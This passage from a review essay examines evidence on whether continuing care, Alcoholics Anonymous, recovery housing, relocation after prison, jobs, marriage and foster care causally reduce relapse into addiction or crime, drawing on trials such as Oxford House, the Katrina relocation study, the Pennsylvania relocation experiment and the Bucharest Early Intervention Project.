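The simple prediction from learning theory therefore seems wrong, or at least incomplete. Perhaps a few months without cocaine let some patients find work or repair a marriage, which gave them other reasons to stay off it. None of these studies tested that explanation.

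Rewarding patients for longer also helps, but most of the evidence comes from the period when they are still earning rewards. The continuing-care review describes a trial by Kirby and colleagues in which methadone patients who used cocaine earned rewards for either 12 or 36 weeks. The 36-week group had more clean tests between weeks 24 and 36, but it was the only group still earning rewards then.

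### Lighter support after treatment

Continuing care is support that continues after initial treatment ends, usually at a lower intensity. *Treating Alcoholism As a Chronic Disease* counts 20 controlled studies since the late 1980s, ten of which had clearly positive results. Day and colleagues report a later meta-analysis of 19 randomised trials that compared continuing care with little or none. It found a small but significant benefit at the end of the support and at later follow-up, so some of the gain outlasts the support.

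Longer programmes tend to have better results. *The Continuing Care Model of Substance Use Treatment* concludes that one or two months of continuing care add little or nothing to abstinence rates, and that at least 12 months seem necessary to raise them above roughly 65%. These thresholds come from comparisons between programmes that treated different patients. Patients who are doing well are also more likely to keep attending, so some of the apparent benefit of a long programme may be due to which patients stay in it.

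A clinic can make support much cheaper by moving it to the telephone. In the programmes Day and colleagues review, a counsellor calls for five to 30 minutes, weekly at first and later monthly, over 12 weeks to a year. For alcohol problems, the calls work at least as well as meeting in person, with small to moderate benefits in most trials, but any benefit seems to disappear once they end. The results for drug users are more mixed, and some studies found that the calls made things worse. Patients with both an addiction and a serious psychiatric disorder, who are among those who need support most, gained nothing from a 12-week programme of calls.

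A smartphone app can provide even lighter support. A-CHESS, for example, includes a location feature that helps users stay away from places that trigger craving. Adding the app to usual care raised by 65% the odds that people were abstinent from alcohol 12 months after residential treatment. The benefit seems to have come from users attending more outpatient treatment, so the app may have worked mainly by keeping them in touch with a clinic. In another trial, daily reporting of drinking to an automated telephone system made no difference on most measures.

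Recovery management check-ups follow the medical comparison most closely. Every three months, a worker interviews the patient and tests his urine. If he has started using again, a colleague talks to him about returning to treatment and helps with practical obstacles such as transport. In three randomised trials, this produced modest but reliable benefits over assessment alone or usual care, including a quicker return to treatment. These trials are the best evidence here that support can be reduced, but it is reduced only for patients who stay well, and those who relapse get full treatment again.

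All this research on continuing care comes from the United States, where an insurance plan may fix the length of initial treatment. Day and colleagues point out that community treatment in Britain is free and rarely has a fixed end, so continuing care may add less there.

### Alcoholics Anonymous

Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) offers free support for as long as a member wants it. Members meet in groups to help one another stay sober and work through a programme of 12 steps, with no professional in charge. Vederhus and Kristensen (2006), in *High effectiveness of self-help programs after drug addiction therapy*, followed 114 Norwegian patients who had joined AA or its equivalent for drug users after treatment. Two years later, 81% of those still attending regularly had been abstinent for the previous six months, compared with 26% of those who no longer took part. But someone who starts drinking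 again often stops going to meetings, so relapse may be the cause of the absence just as easily as the result.

Randomised trials avoid most of this problem. The standard review of them is Kelly, Humphreys and Ferri (2020), *Alcoholics Anonymous and other 12-step programs for alcohol use disorder*, published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. It covers 27 studies with 10,565 participants. The main result comes from two trials, with 1,936 participants, that compared a standardised therapy encouraging patients to join AA with other therapies. After a year, patients in the AA-based therapy were 1.21 times as likely to have been continuously abstinent (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.42). If 30 out of 100 patients stayed abstinent after another therapy, about 36 would after this one. The advantage was similar after two and three years.

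The therapies did about equally well on several other measures. In the first year, for instance, there was no clear difference in the share of days without drinking or in how much people drank on drinking days. So the AA-based therapy seems to help more people stop altogether without giving more help to those who continue, as one might expect of a programme whose goal is abstinence.

Saitz, in *Are Alcoholics Anonymous and Other 12-step Programs Effective for Alcohol Use Disorder?*, objects that the trials tested professional therapy that promotes AA, not AA itself. He is right, but researchers could hardly test AA itself, because anyone may attend its meetings. Patients in the comparison groups could go too, which probably made the difference between groups smaller. The benefit after three years is also hard to classify, because the therapy may have had a lasting effect only by leading patients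 to support they could keep using indefinitely.

### The Oxford House trial

Oxford Houses are ordinary rented houses in which people recovering from addiction live together without staff. Residents share the rent and other costs, elect house officers every six months and settle disputes by majority vote. They can stay as long as they like, provided they don't drink, use drugs or behave disruptively. The United States had more than 1,200 Oxford Houses in 2006 and now has over 3,000.

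Jason, Olson and colleagues (2006), in *Communal Housing Settings Enhance Substance Abuse Recovery*, randomly assigned 150 people in Illinois who were leaving residential treatment to an Oxford House or to usual care. People in usual care made their own arrangements, with referrals from a caseworker, and might attend outpatient treatment or a self-help group. The participants' average age was about 37, 62% were women and 77% were African American. The researchers interviewed them every six months for two years. The table gives the results after two years.

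| Outcome after two years | Oxford House | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any substance use in the past six months | 31.3% | 64.8% |
| Employed in the past month | 76.1% | 48.6% |
| Monthly income | $989 | $440 |
| In prison or jail | 3% | 9% |
| Awaiting criminal charges | 0% | 5.6% |
| Living in their own home | 40% | 13% |

Vilsaint and colleagues give abstinence rates of 65% and 31% for this trial, but they seem to have confused use with abstinence. The figures for use imply that 69% of the Oxford House group and 35% of the usual-care group were abstinent. Fourteen mothers in the Oxford House group regained custody of children and one lost it, while six in usual care regained custody and two lost it. Nobody tested whether the difference in custody could be due to chance.

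These are very large effects for addiction research. Many residents had left their house on good terms before the final interview, which suggests that the gain outlasted the stay. But they may still have had support from friends they made there. Oxford House participants came to know more people in recovery, while in usual care the number of heavy drinkers in people's social circles rose. The result also fits the surroundings view, because people in an Oxford House have a new address and new company as well as help.

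How long people must stay is less clear. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Oxford Houses offer both recovery benefits and cost savings*, 84% of those who stayed at least six months were abstinent at two years, against 54% of those who left earlier. But Oxford Houses evict residents who drink or use drugs, so a relapse can cause a short stay. A trial that randomly assigned people to shorter or longer stays would help settle this, but Vilsaint and colleagues know of none.

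A cost study of 129 of the participants estimated a net benefit of about $29,000 per Oxford House resident over the two years, compared with usual care (95% confidence interval roughly $12,000 to $46,000). Most of the saving came from a difference in illegal activity. In a sample this small, a few very active offenders can change the estimate a lot, but even $12,000 is a good return on housing that the residents largely pay for themselves.

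### Later trials of recovery housing

The second randomised trial was less favourable. Jason's group assigned each of 270 people with criminal records to an Oxford House, a therapeutic community with trained staff, or usual care. The participants were mostly men and had been in prison or jail ten times on average.

| Outcome over two years | Oxford House | Therapeutic community | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
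| No alcohol throughout | 66% | 40% | 49% |
| No other drugs throughout | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| Paid days worked in the past month | 11.3 | 6.4 | 8.5 |
| Earnings in the past month | $680 | $319 | $579 |
| Net benefit per person | $12,738 | −$7,510 | $3,804 |

The houses helped people avoid alcohol, but alcohol was the main problem for only 15% of participants. The three groups did not differ significantly in their use of the drugs that had brought most of them into treatment. Doleac, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Which prisoner reentry programs work?*, reanalysed the data because the way researchers collect and analyse results can bring back the biases that randomisation removes. They found that people assigned to an Oxford House spent about two more days a month locked up than those in usual care, whereas Jason's group had found no difference. The new result is statistically weak (p <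 0.10), and the reanalysis left out continuous abstinence and the cost comparison. Vilsaint and colleagues doubt the result because other measures of crime slightly favoured Oxford House. At the least, the second trial gives no good evidence that the houses keep people out of prison.

A study of 200 women who had recently been in prison compared Oxford House with usual care and found no difference in drug use, work or arrests. The researchers assigned women to an Oxford House when a place was free, so the groups may have differed from the start. Four women in usual care died and none in the Oxford House group did, so Vilsaint and colleagues describe Oxford House as potentially lifesaving. That claim is premature because there were so few deaths and no statistical test.

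The best results for drug users come from another kind of house, recovery housing where the rent is paid on condition that residents pass regular drug tests. Tuten and colleagues worked with 243 people who had just completed opioid detoxification, and paid the rent of some of them for 12 weeks if they tested negative for opioids and cocaine. Over six months of follow-up, 37% of this group were abstinent, compared with 13% in usual care and 50% in a third group that had therapy as well as housing. The design can't separate the effect of the housing from the effect of the condition attached to the rent.

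## Do a new place, work and relationships cause people to stop offending?

People who move to another town, find steady work or marry after prison tend to commit fewer crimes than people who don't. But this difference may be due to what statisticians call selection. As with Sampson and Laub's married men, these people may have changed first, and the move, job or marriage may be only a sign of that change.

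The best evidence comes from cases where something other than a man's own choice determined whether he moved or got a job, as the army's timetable did for Robins's soldiers. Such evidence on moving comes from a hurricane that displaced people and a handful of experiments, and on work from some randomised job programmes. Researchers can't randomly assign people to marry, so there are no comparable experiments on marriage.

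### Hurricane Katrina

In August 2005 Hurricane Katrina wrecked many of the New Orleans neighbourhoods where former prisoners usually lived. The sociologist David Kirk saw that some people leaving Louisiana's prisons over the next few months could not go home, even if they wanted to. Normally about 75% of prisoners from the New Orleans area return to the parish (county) they came from, according to *Rental Assistance and a Fresh Start to Spur Criminal Desistance* (Kirk, 2023). After the storm only about half did, and the rest settled in other parishes.

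In *Hurricane Katrina gave former prisoners a fresh start in new cities*, Kirk (2020) compares everyone from the area who left prison in the first six months after the storm with everyone who had left a few years before it. He estimates that 46% of those who moved to another parish went back to prison within eight years, compared with 59% of those who returned home. Moving to the next neighbourhood helped much less than moving to another city or parish.

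His first analysis, which covered the year after release, had put the difference at 15 percentage points. If both estimates are right, nearly all the benefit came in the first year and then lasted. In another analysis, of the first three years, he found that the movers were never at higher risk of going back to prison than the people who went home. So moving doesn't seem to have merely delayed their return to prison.

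Kirk interviewed a man he calls Vernon, who had been to prison four times. After his third sentence Vernon found God, went through drug treatment and meant to change, but he returned to his old surroundings, relapsed and was soon back in prison. Much the same happened after the fourth. Then the storm forced him out of New Orleans, and he had avoided drugs and crime since. His case fits the view that new surroundings help people stop offending, though getting older may also have helped him stop.

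### How the storm isolates the effect of moving

Suppose 2,000 people from New Orleans left prison before the storm and another 2,000 left after it. 500 people in the first group (25%) and 1,000 in the second (50%) settled in a new parish. Over eight years, 1,120 people in the first group and 1,055 in the second went back to prison. These numbers are invented, except for the percentages who moved.

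It would not help to compare the movers in the second group with the people in that group who went home, because some of those movers had chosen to leave. The trick is to compare the two whole groups. Each contains people who would have moved with or without a storm, and people who would have gone home in either case. If the groups are otherwise alike, these people add the same number of returns to both totals. The difference of 65 must then come from the other 500 people in the second group, who moved only because of the storm. Moving prevented 65 returns among 500 people, or 13 in every 100:

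effect of moving = (52.75% − 56%) / (50% − 25%) = −13 percentage points

Used this way, the storm is what statisticians call an instrument. It changes whether people move, but it must not affect their later behaviour or their chance of going to prison in any other way. Kirk's own analysis is more elaborate but depends on the same idea.

The result applies only to people who moved because of the storm. They had not planned a new start and were no more ready for one than the people who went home before them, so if moving helped them, they did not need to change their minds first.

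The weak point is the assumption that Katrina affected returns to prison only by making people move. The storm also flooded the courts and the jail, scattered the police and created a lot of building work, and any of these could have kept people out of prison wherever they lived. Because the calculation divides by 25%, a one-percentage-point drop in returns to prison caused by the disruption alone would add four points to the estimated effect of moving. The gap also seems to have opened in the first year, when the disruption was greatest, which adds to the concern. The disruption seems unlikely to explain all 13 points, but the true effect of moving could well be smaller.

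### Neighbourhoods with many former prisoners

The storm also changed how many former prisoners lived near one another. Pacific Standard's *Start Sending Parolees to New Neighborhoods* reports that only one in five parolees (people released under supervision) went back to New Orleans and the rest spread out across the state. The number of parolees therefore changed sharply in some neighbourhoods and stayed the same in others. According to The Society Pages, Kirk compared these two kinds of neighbourhood, allowing for differences in local conditions such as the availability of housing.

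He found that parolees were more likely to return to prison if they lived in neighbourhoods with more parolees. In neighbourhoods where five in every 1,000 residents had recently left prison, 34% of parolees went back within a year, according to The Marshall Project's *You Can't Go Home Again* (2015). In similarly poor neighbourhoods with one in every 1,000, the figure was 22%. Pacific Standard reports that in a community of 200,000 people where 20% of parolees go back within a year, 200 more parolees would raise the rate to 22.2%. That means each extra parolee per 1,000 residents multiplies the rate by 1.11, which agrees with the first set of figures, since four extra parolees per 1,000 would raise a rate of 22% to about 33%.

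Some of these people went back to prison for breaking parole rules, and officers may watch a neighbourhood more closely when many of their cases live there. But if the effect is real, a move can help both by taking a man away from his old friends and by giving him fewer neighbours who have just left prison. A policy that swapped Baltimore's parolees with Washington's would separate them all from their old friends without reducing the number of parolees in either city.

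### The Pennsylvania experiment

In 1976 the sociologist James Jacobs called for a proper experiment on relocating prisoners. *Residential Relocation and Recidivism* (Nakamura, 2018) reports one that began in Pennsylvania in 2013. About half of the state's parolees go first to a halfway house, a supervised hostel where they typically stay for several months, so researchers could choose their destination at random.

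Staff asked 14,302 people bound for halfway houses whether they would accept a place outside their home area. Of the 2,553 who said yes, about a quarter were eligible. The experiment excluded women, sex offenders, arsonists, people with severe medical or mental health problems, and anyone from outside Philadelphia, Pittsburgh, Harrisburg and their surrounding counties. It randomly assigned 336 men to a halfway house in one of the two other areas and 311 to one in their own. The two closest cities are about 100 miles apart, so a man who moved could not easily see his old friends.

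The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the men assigned to move and those assigned to go home. A negative number means the men assigned to move did better. The figure after each ± is the margin of error, calculated from Nakamura's standard errors. A difference smaller than its margin could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 18 months | Within 24 months |
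|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | −4.9 ± 4.9 | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −3.5 ± 10.4 | −4.6 ± 15.1 |
| Arrest for a violent or sexual crime | −4.1 ± 2.7 | −3.2 ± 4.3 | −4.0 ± 6.1 | −6.4 ± 8.8 |
| Any return to prison | −1.2 ± 6.5 | −0.3 ± 8.6 | −4.1 ± 10.8 | −0.7 ± 15.1 |
| Return to prison after a new arrest | −2.8 ± 3.1 | −9.4 ± 5.9 | −12.6 ± 7.8 | −10.3 ± 11.4 |

Nakamura concludes that moving brings modest benefits that fade after a year. The claim of modest benefits is fair, though the effect on all arrests is clearly significant only at three months, when it was 3.1 points. The fading is less certain. Men joined the experiment over nearly three years, so the later figures cover fewer of them and have margins of error twice as large. The results are compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of 7 points that lasted for two years.

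Of the men assigned to move, 77% did. They were free to refuse or change their minds, and some went to approved private homes, absconded or had to serve another sentence. The random draw can still serve as an instrument for moving, as the storm did. Dividing the 7.3-point effect of being assigned to move by 0.77 gives an effect of about 9 points for the men who moved, matching Nakamura's fuller calculation.

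A lower arrest rate might only mean that the police in a new city didn't recognise these men. To check this, Nakamura looked at arrests for violent and sexual crimes, which should depend less on whether an officer recognises someone. Those arrests fell too, at least in the first nine months.

The results for prison are harder to explain. Within a year, the men assigned to move were 9.4 percentage points less likely to go back to prison after a new arrest, but just as likely to go back overall. They must have been about 9 points more likely to go back without an arrest, usually for breaking a parole rule such as a curfew. Nakamura reasonably treats these returns as a poor measure of crime, but they may have prevented some new arrests, because a man in prison for a missed curfew can't be arrested for burglary. Living far from home may also have made the rules harder to keep.

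The experiment doesn't repeat the Katrina result on returns to prison. Its first-year estimate is close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a reduction of 15 points. One possible reason is that everyone in the experiment lived in a halfway house full of other parolees, so it tested the effect of separating parolees from old friends, but not of spreading parolees out. Another is that the Pennsylvanians could go home whenever they left the halfway house, while many people from New Orleans no longer had a home to return to. If going home explained the weak results, men who stayed away longer should have done better. Nakamura found no such pattern, but the men who left a halfway house early may have been those doing best, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

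### Who gained, and who lost family support

Moving away from old friends usually means moving away from family too. A relative can offer a former prisoner a bed, meals and the name of someone who is hiring. One man in the Pennsylvania experiment said that at home he could get food and clothes from his family, and he worried that local agencies in the new county would refuse to help an outsider.

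But families can also draw people back into crime. In an earlier survey of released prisoners in Maryland, which Nakamura cites, about 40% had a relative in prison and about 70% had one with a drug or alcohol problem. A 1974 Dutch study of young offenders found that those who went back to their old address reoffended more often than those who moved, but moving helped those from stable families less.

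The Pennsylvania results partly agree with the Dutch ones. Among men who had received no visits in prison, moving reduced returns after a new arrest by 15.7 points in the first year. Among those who had received visits, the reduction was only 5 points, which could be chance. On every measure, men with visitors did about as well after moving as they would have done at home, or slightly better, so the detailed results don't support Nakamura's statement that they ran a higher risk if they moved. They seem to have benefited less than the others, perhaps because they had more to give up by moving.

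Moving reduced arrests by 14.7 points among married men and by 6.5 points among single men. The experiment included fewer than 80 married men, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that separation harmed them, even though a wife 100 miles away can't easily check where her husband has been.

Moving helped men with a drug problem most. It reduced their first-year arrests by 11.1 points and their returns after an arrest by 14 points, while both effects were close to zero for other men. We would expect this if familiar streets and dealers act as cues for drug use. In Louisiana, however, Kirk found that moving helped people both with and without a history of addiction. Moving also appeared to help older men more. It reduced arrests by 15 points among men over 40 and did not reduce them among men under about 28, though a gap of this size could still be due to chance. With four outcomes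 and several ways of dividing the men, a few large differences would appear by chance even if moving affected everyone equally.

All of these men had volunteered, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to people whom the state forced to move. The volunteers had fewer previous arrests than the men who refused and were less likely to have had visitors, so many of them may have known they had little to lose by leaving.

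### The Maryland pilot

Halfway houses may themselves encourage crime, so Kirk's Maryland programme instead offered men leaving prison six months' free rent in a private flat. It sent men from Baltimore to Prince George's County, about 40 miles away near Washington, and men from Prince George's to Baltimore. Kirk ran two versions of the experiment in 2015 and 2016, with 30 men in all.

In the first version, six men drew free housing in the other area and nine drew it in their own. Since both groups had free housing, any difference should have come from the move. None of the 15 was arrested within a year. In the second version, eight men drew free housing in the other area and seven got no housing. Two of the eight (25%) and four of the seven (57%) were arrested.

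In an article for general readers, Kirk calls this second result "a substantial effect" and gives only the percentages. The research paper, *The impact of residential change and housing stability on recidivism* (Kirk, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.315). The study's design also can't separate the effect of moving from the effect of free rent.

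In each version of the pilot, only half of the men assigned by lot to a flat elsewhere moved into one. In the second version, one of the four men who moved in was arrested, and so was one of the four who didn't, so the arrests give no sign that the flat itself made the difference. The pilot mainly showed that such an experiment is possible.

Interviews with nine of the men suggest how a move might help. Kirk describes a man he calls Eddie, who got no housing and went to his father's house on the day he left prison. The father, an alcoholic, threw a party and invited the neighbours. Within two weeks old acquaintances were offering Eddie drugs to use and to sell, and he was soon arrested. Pierre, another man without housing, applied to a programme in Baltimore that turned him down because he wasn't from there. He slept at friends' homes, drank with them, and faced three drug charges about six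 weeks after his release.

Randy, aged 24, moved to Baltimore, where he had a free flat. He found work in a fast-food restaurant and then a second job stocking shelves, and cut off almost everyone but his family. An old friend offered to bring him into the drug trade, and he said no. Kirk suggests that it was easier to refuse because Randy no longer lived among his old friends. Randy himself said that he didn't want to go back to old friendships, which is what we would expect him to say if the identity view is right. Three cases are too few to decide between the two explanations, but Eddie's case shows that a man's resolve may be tested on his first day home.

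### Moving to Opportunity and the question of distance

The largest experiment on moving produced no lasting drop in arrests. In the 1990s the American government's Moving to Opportunity programme randomly offered poor families in public housing in five cities vouchers to rent homes in less poor neighbourhoods. After four to seven years, girls had fewer arrests for violent and property crime, but boys had more arrests for property crime. After about ten years both effects had largely disappeared, as Nakamura recounts, and the families who received vouchers were no less likely to face arrest or prison than those who didn't.

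Kirk and others argue that the families didn't move far enough. More than 80% moved less than ten miles, so teenagers could still see their old friends. In Gautreaux, an earlier Chicago programme, sons of families who moved to the suburbs had fewer arrests than boys whose families stayed in the city, but daughters who moved to the suburbs had more convictions than girls who stayed. A Chicago study by Sharkey and Sampson found more violence among adolescents who moved within the city and less among those who left it. A British study found that young offenders who left London were less likely to be reconvicted than those who stayed.

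The argument is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned families to short or long moves, so families that leave Chicago may differ in many ways from those that move a few streets. The Pennsylvania experiment did impose a long distance, but its effects were still modest.

Moving to Opportunity is also little evidence about relapse because most of the people in it were not former offenders. In a 2017 study by Vogel and colleagues, moving to another county was followed by less delinquency among young people who had already been delinquent, and made no difference to the others. Moving to Opportunity tested whether a better neighbourhood reduces crime in general. Its failure to show this is not much evidence against the idea Kirk and Nakamura examined, that people are helped by leaving the neighbourhood where they got into trouble, even if the new one is just as poor.

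### Does a job stop people offending?

In the 1970s, the American National Supported Work programme offered temporary subsidised jobs to a random selection of people who struggled to find work, many of whom had criminal records. In *Work as a Turning Point in the Life Course of Criminals* (2000), Christopher Uggen reanalysed the results for offenders. Those aged 27 or older who were offered a job reported less crime and fewer arrests than those who were not, but the offer made little difference to younger offenders.

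The random draw rules out the possibility that only reformed offenders found work. It doesn't show why age matters. Older men may be readier to change, or a low-paid job may be worth more to a man with children and rent to pay. The older men in Pennsylvania also seemed to gain more from moving, so readiness may matter for places as well as jobs.

Later trials of transitional jobs, which last a few months and are meant to lead to ordinary work, have had mixed results. In a trial with 977 participants, the research organisation MDRC tested a programme for former prisoners in New York run by the Center for Employment Opportunities. The gain in employment came mostly from the temporary jobs and soon faded. But over three years, people in the programme were less likely than the control group to be convicted again or return to prison. This effect was mainly among those who had joined within three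 months of leaving prison. In a similar trial with men in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and St Paul, temporary jobs did not reduce reoffending.

The New York result fits poorly with the theory that a job restrains a man because he has something to lose, since most participants no longer had the job by the third year. It fits better with the idea that the first weeks after prison are especially dangerous, and that anything that fills them usefully can have a lasting benefit. However, none of these trials tested the steady jobs Sampson and Laub had in mind, which researchers cannot assign at random.

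The best available evidence on whether steady jobs cause men to stop offending comes from when they stop. If work is the cause, men should still be offending when they start a job and should stop afterwards. Torbjørn Skardhamar and Jukka Savolainen tested this in *Changes in Criminal Offending Around the Time of Job Entry* (2014), using Norwegian records of 783 men with serious criminal histories who had entered stable employment. Most had stopped offending before the job began, and their offending fell no further afterwards. Less than 2% were active offenders who found work and then largely gave up crime.

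This is strong evidence that a steady job is usually a result of change, though not quite as strong as it looks, because men who keep committing crimes are likely to lose their jobs or go to prison, and so seldom appear in a study of stable employment. The job may still have been useful. A man who has been out of trouble for a year might have relapsed in the second year without it, and a study that measures only a fall in offending would miss this benefit. To detect it, researchers would have to compare men like him with similar men who had stopped offending and then failed to find work.

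### Does marriage?

Sampson and Laub studied marriage again in *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006), written with Christopher Wimer. They compared periods when a man was married with periods when the same man was not, using the Gluecks' records of the 500 delinquent boys and the longer histories of the 52 men interviewed later.

To deal with selection, the researchers used each man's history to estimate how likely he was to be married in a given year, and gave more weight to years in which his actual marital status was unlikely. If a man was married in a year when his estimated chance of being married was 20%, that year counted as five years (1/0.2). If the chance was 80%, it counted as 1.25 years (1/0.8). After this weighting, the married and unmarried years should be alike in everything the researchers had measured. Marriage was associated with about 35% lower odds of offending. For a man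 with a 50% chance of committing a crime in a given year if unmarried, that would mean a chance of about 39% if married.

The method can balance only what the records contain, and they don't show when a man decided to settle down. Torkild Lyngstad and Skardhamar therefore examined timing in *Changes in Criminal Offending around the Time of Marriage* (2013), again with Norwegian registers. Men's offending fell over the years before they married and did not fall further afterwards.

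However, the influence of a marriage is harder to date than that of a job. A couple may have lived together for years before the wedding, especially in Norway, and a girlfriend can discourage crime as much as a wife can. The decline in offending before the wedding could therefore be an effect of the relationship, or it could equally be the reason the girlfriend stayed. The Norwegian results do show that the wedding itself changes little. Sampson and Laub would readily accept this, since they always stressed the quality of the bond.

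Comparing identical twins can partly separate the effect of marriage from selection, because they share their genes and their upbringing. Alexandra Burt and colleagues (2010), in *Does Marriage Inhibit Antisocial Behavior?*, followed male twins from age 17 to 29. Men who later married were already less antisocial beforehand, which is evidence of selection. But when only one of a pair of identical twins had married, he was also less antisocial afterwards than his brother. This suggests that marriage has some effect of its own, although twins can still differ in ways that influence which of them marries.

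### Which turning points have causal support

Moving away has the best support of the three. Evidence from a disaster and a randomised experiment suggests that it keeps some people from reoffending in the first year, and the disaster evidence suggests that the benefit can last. The size of the effect is uncertain, and the Pennsylvania experiment found no overall reduction in returns to prison. A temporary job can help, especially for older people and those just out of prison, but it did not help in several cities. Most of the visible drop in offending seems to come before people start a steady job or marry, and it is still unknown whether the job or marriage then prevents relapse.

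The Katrina result is also the strongest evidence against the claim that people must see themselves differently before they stop offending, since many of those who benefited had not chosen to leave. But 46% of the people who moved still went back to prison within eight years.

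## Do foster homes, accepting communities and mentors prevent a return?

Researchers can't randomly assign spouses, but they have randomly assigned abandoned children to foster parents and released prisoners to groups of volunteers. Such trials can show whether a relationship causes an improvement. Whether the improvement outlasts the relationship is harder to show, because relationships rarely end at random. Foster parents are more likely to give up on a boy who steals from them, and if he keeps stealing afterwards, losing the family may look like the cause even if he would have kept stealing anyway.

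### Foster families in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. It began in 2001, when Romania had tens of thousands of children in institutions and Bucharest had hardly any foster care. The researchers recruited 56 foster families and drew slips from a hat to assign 136 abandoned children, on average 22 months old, to either foster care or care as usual. Care as usual at first meant staying in the institution. Social workers visited the foster families and encouraged the parents to commit emotionally to the child.

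These children were too young to have bad habits to break, so the trial is mostly about recovery from neglect. Only its results on behaviour are directly relevant to relapse. But it is the best available evidence on whether a new family changes how a child turns out, and researchers have followed the children into their twenties.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King and colleagues, 2023) pooled 7,088 test scores and ratings collected up to the age of 16–18. Averaged over all ages, the foster care group was ahead by 0.39 standard deviations in IQ and 0.28 in physical growth. The largest effect was on reactive attachment disorder, in which a child doesn't turn to any adult for comfort. Its symptoms were 0.61 standard deviations lower in the foster care group. Foster care had no clear effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)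 or on the one measure of brain activity.

All these figures compare the children by the group the researchers first assigned them to, wherever they later lived, so foster care must be the cause of the differences. The figures probably understate the benefit of growing up in a family rather than an institution, because all but 13 of the children in the comparison group had also moved into families by the age of 18. The trial therefore ended up comparing earlier placement in a family with later placement.

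The gap between the groups was about as wide in late adolescence as at two and a half, although the Romanian government took over support of the foster families from the project when the children were four and a half. By contrast, foster care made almost no difference to externalising problems, such as aggression and rule-breaking, in early childhood, but a clear difference had appeared by adolescence. Between 12 and 16, the average number of externalising symptoms rose from 2.9 to 4.4 with care as usual and from 1.7 to 2.6 with foster care.

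The trial's evidence on callousness is weaker. According to a review, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, children in foster care and children in care as usual had similar average scores at age 12 for traits such as lack of guilt or concern for others, but those in care as usual were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off. Because the averages were similar, that ratio could depend on a few children near the cut-off, so it is not enough to conclude that foster care made these children kinder.

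Two follow-ups from 2026 extend into adulthood. *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 93 of the original children at an average age of nearly 19. In practical skills such as communication and looking after themselves, the foster care group performed like typical people aged 15.2 and the comparison group like people aged 12.5. Both groups were well behind young people who had never lived in an institution. In the other follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, the foster care group did worse than the comparison group. At an average age of 22.6, they were heavier and had larger waists, perhaps because they had grown so fast after leaving the institution.

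Hedrih adds that the quality of care the children received at 12 and 16, as rated by project staff, statistically accounted for at least part of the benefit. If so, the lasting gap may come less from the care the first foster family gave at age two than from the better care many of the children were still receiving ten years later. But nobody assigned the quality of care at random, and an easy teenager may bring out better care than a difficult one.

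### Children who lost their first foster family

By late adolescence, 37 of the 65 children in the foster care group had left their first foster family. If the benefit of foster care depended on staying with that family, these children should have lost some of it. In early and middle childhood, King and colleagues found no link between staying with the family and doing well. By adolescence, those who had stayed were 0.37 standard deviations ahead on the cognitive and physical measures and had fewer psychiatric symptoms.

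Psychiatric interviews at 16 show which symptoms differed. The table gives the average number of symptoms in each group.

| Symptoms at 16 | Care as usual (51 people) | Foster care, had left first family (27) | Foster care, still with first family (24) | Never in an institution (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Externalising | 4.26 | 3.46 | 1.61 | 0.88 |
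| ADHD | 4.64 | 5.36 | 2.36 | 0.55 |
| Substance use | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Young people who had lost their first foster family were no more anxious or depressed than those who had stayed with it. But they did not reliably have fewer behaviour problems (externalising symptoms) than young people who had never been offered foster care. The early years in a family therefore seem to have given lasting protection against anxiety and depression, while better behaviour was associated with staying in that family.

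Families may give up on children who behave badly but seldom on children who are sad, which would produce the same pattern even if losing a family did no harm. Zeanah reports in *Recovery from Severe Deprivation* that at four and a half, the children whose placements later broke down did not differ in IQ or psychiatric symptoms from those whose placements lasted. So the families were not giving up on children who had been more difficult from the start. But the published comparisons don't rule out that a child became difficult later, say at nine, and lost his family at ten as a result.

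Research on ordinary foster care doesn't settle the question either, and the three studies described here are all correlational. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Placement Instability* describes an American study of 415 children in which those who had moved most had more emotional and behavioural problems, though the differences were small. Another American study, of 302 children, found no link between moves and behaviour. In an Australian study, children in stable placements improved over eight months, and so did children who kept moving, except in hyperactivity.

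Adding specialist help to foster care may do little. A British trial published in 2025, *Infant mental health services for birth and foster families*, randomly assigned 382 families with children under six entering foster care. Half were offered an intensive mental health service for the children and both sets of parents, and the rest had ordinary social work. After two and a half years, the children's average scores for emotional and behavioural difficulties were 11.5 with the service and 11.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 70% of families received the help they had been assigned, partly because of how British courts handle such cases, so the trial was a weak test of the treatment.

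### Treatment foster care for young offenders

A teenager with a dozen arrests has far more to unlearn than a two-year-old. In Oregon, Patricia Chamberlain and her colleagues developed a form of foster care for such teenagers, now called Treatment Foster Care Oregon. Instead of sending a boy to a group home, a court places him with specially trained foster parents for six months or more. He is the only young offender in the house. He earns points each day for going to school and doing chores, and spends them on privileges. The foster parents always know where he is and keep him away from delinquent friends. Meanwhile, a therapist prepares his own parents for his return by teaching them to run their home in a similar way.

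In the first randomised trial, Chamberlain and Reid (1998) assigned 79 boys to treatment foster care or group homes. The boys in foster care had fewer new criminal charges, and more of them went back to live with relatives. Eddy, Whaley and Chamberlain (2004) later reported that 5% of the foster care boys and 24% of the group-home boys faced two or more charges for violence in the two years after the trial began. In a second randomised trial, girls in treatment foster care also offended less.

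Eddy and Chamberlain (2000) found that, during the placements, boys in foster care had closer supervision, more consistent discipline and less contact with delinquent peers, and that these factors statistically explained the difference in later offending. This supports Warr's idea that marriage reduces offending by separating a man from his friends. But only the type of placement was random, so within either type, boys who were already improving may have chosen better company.

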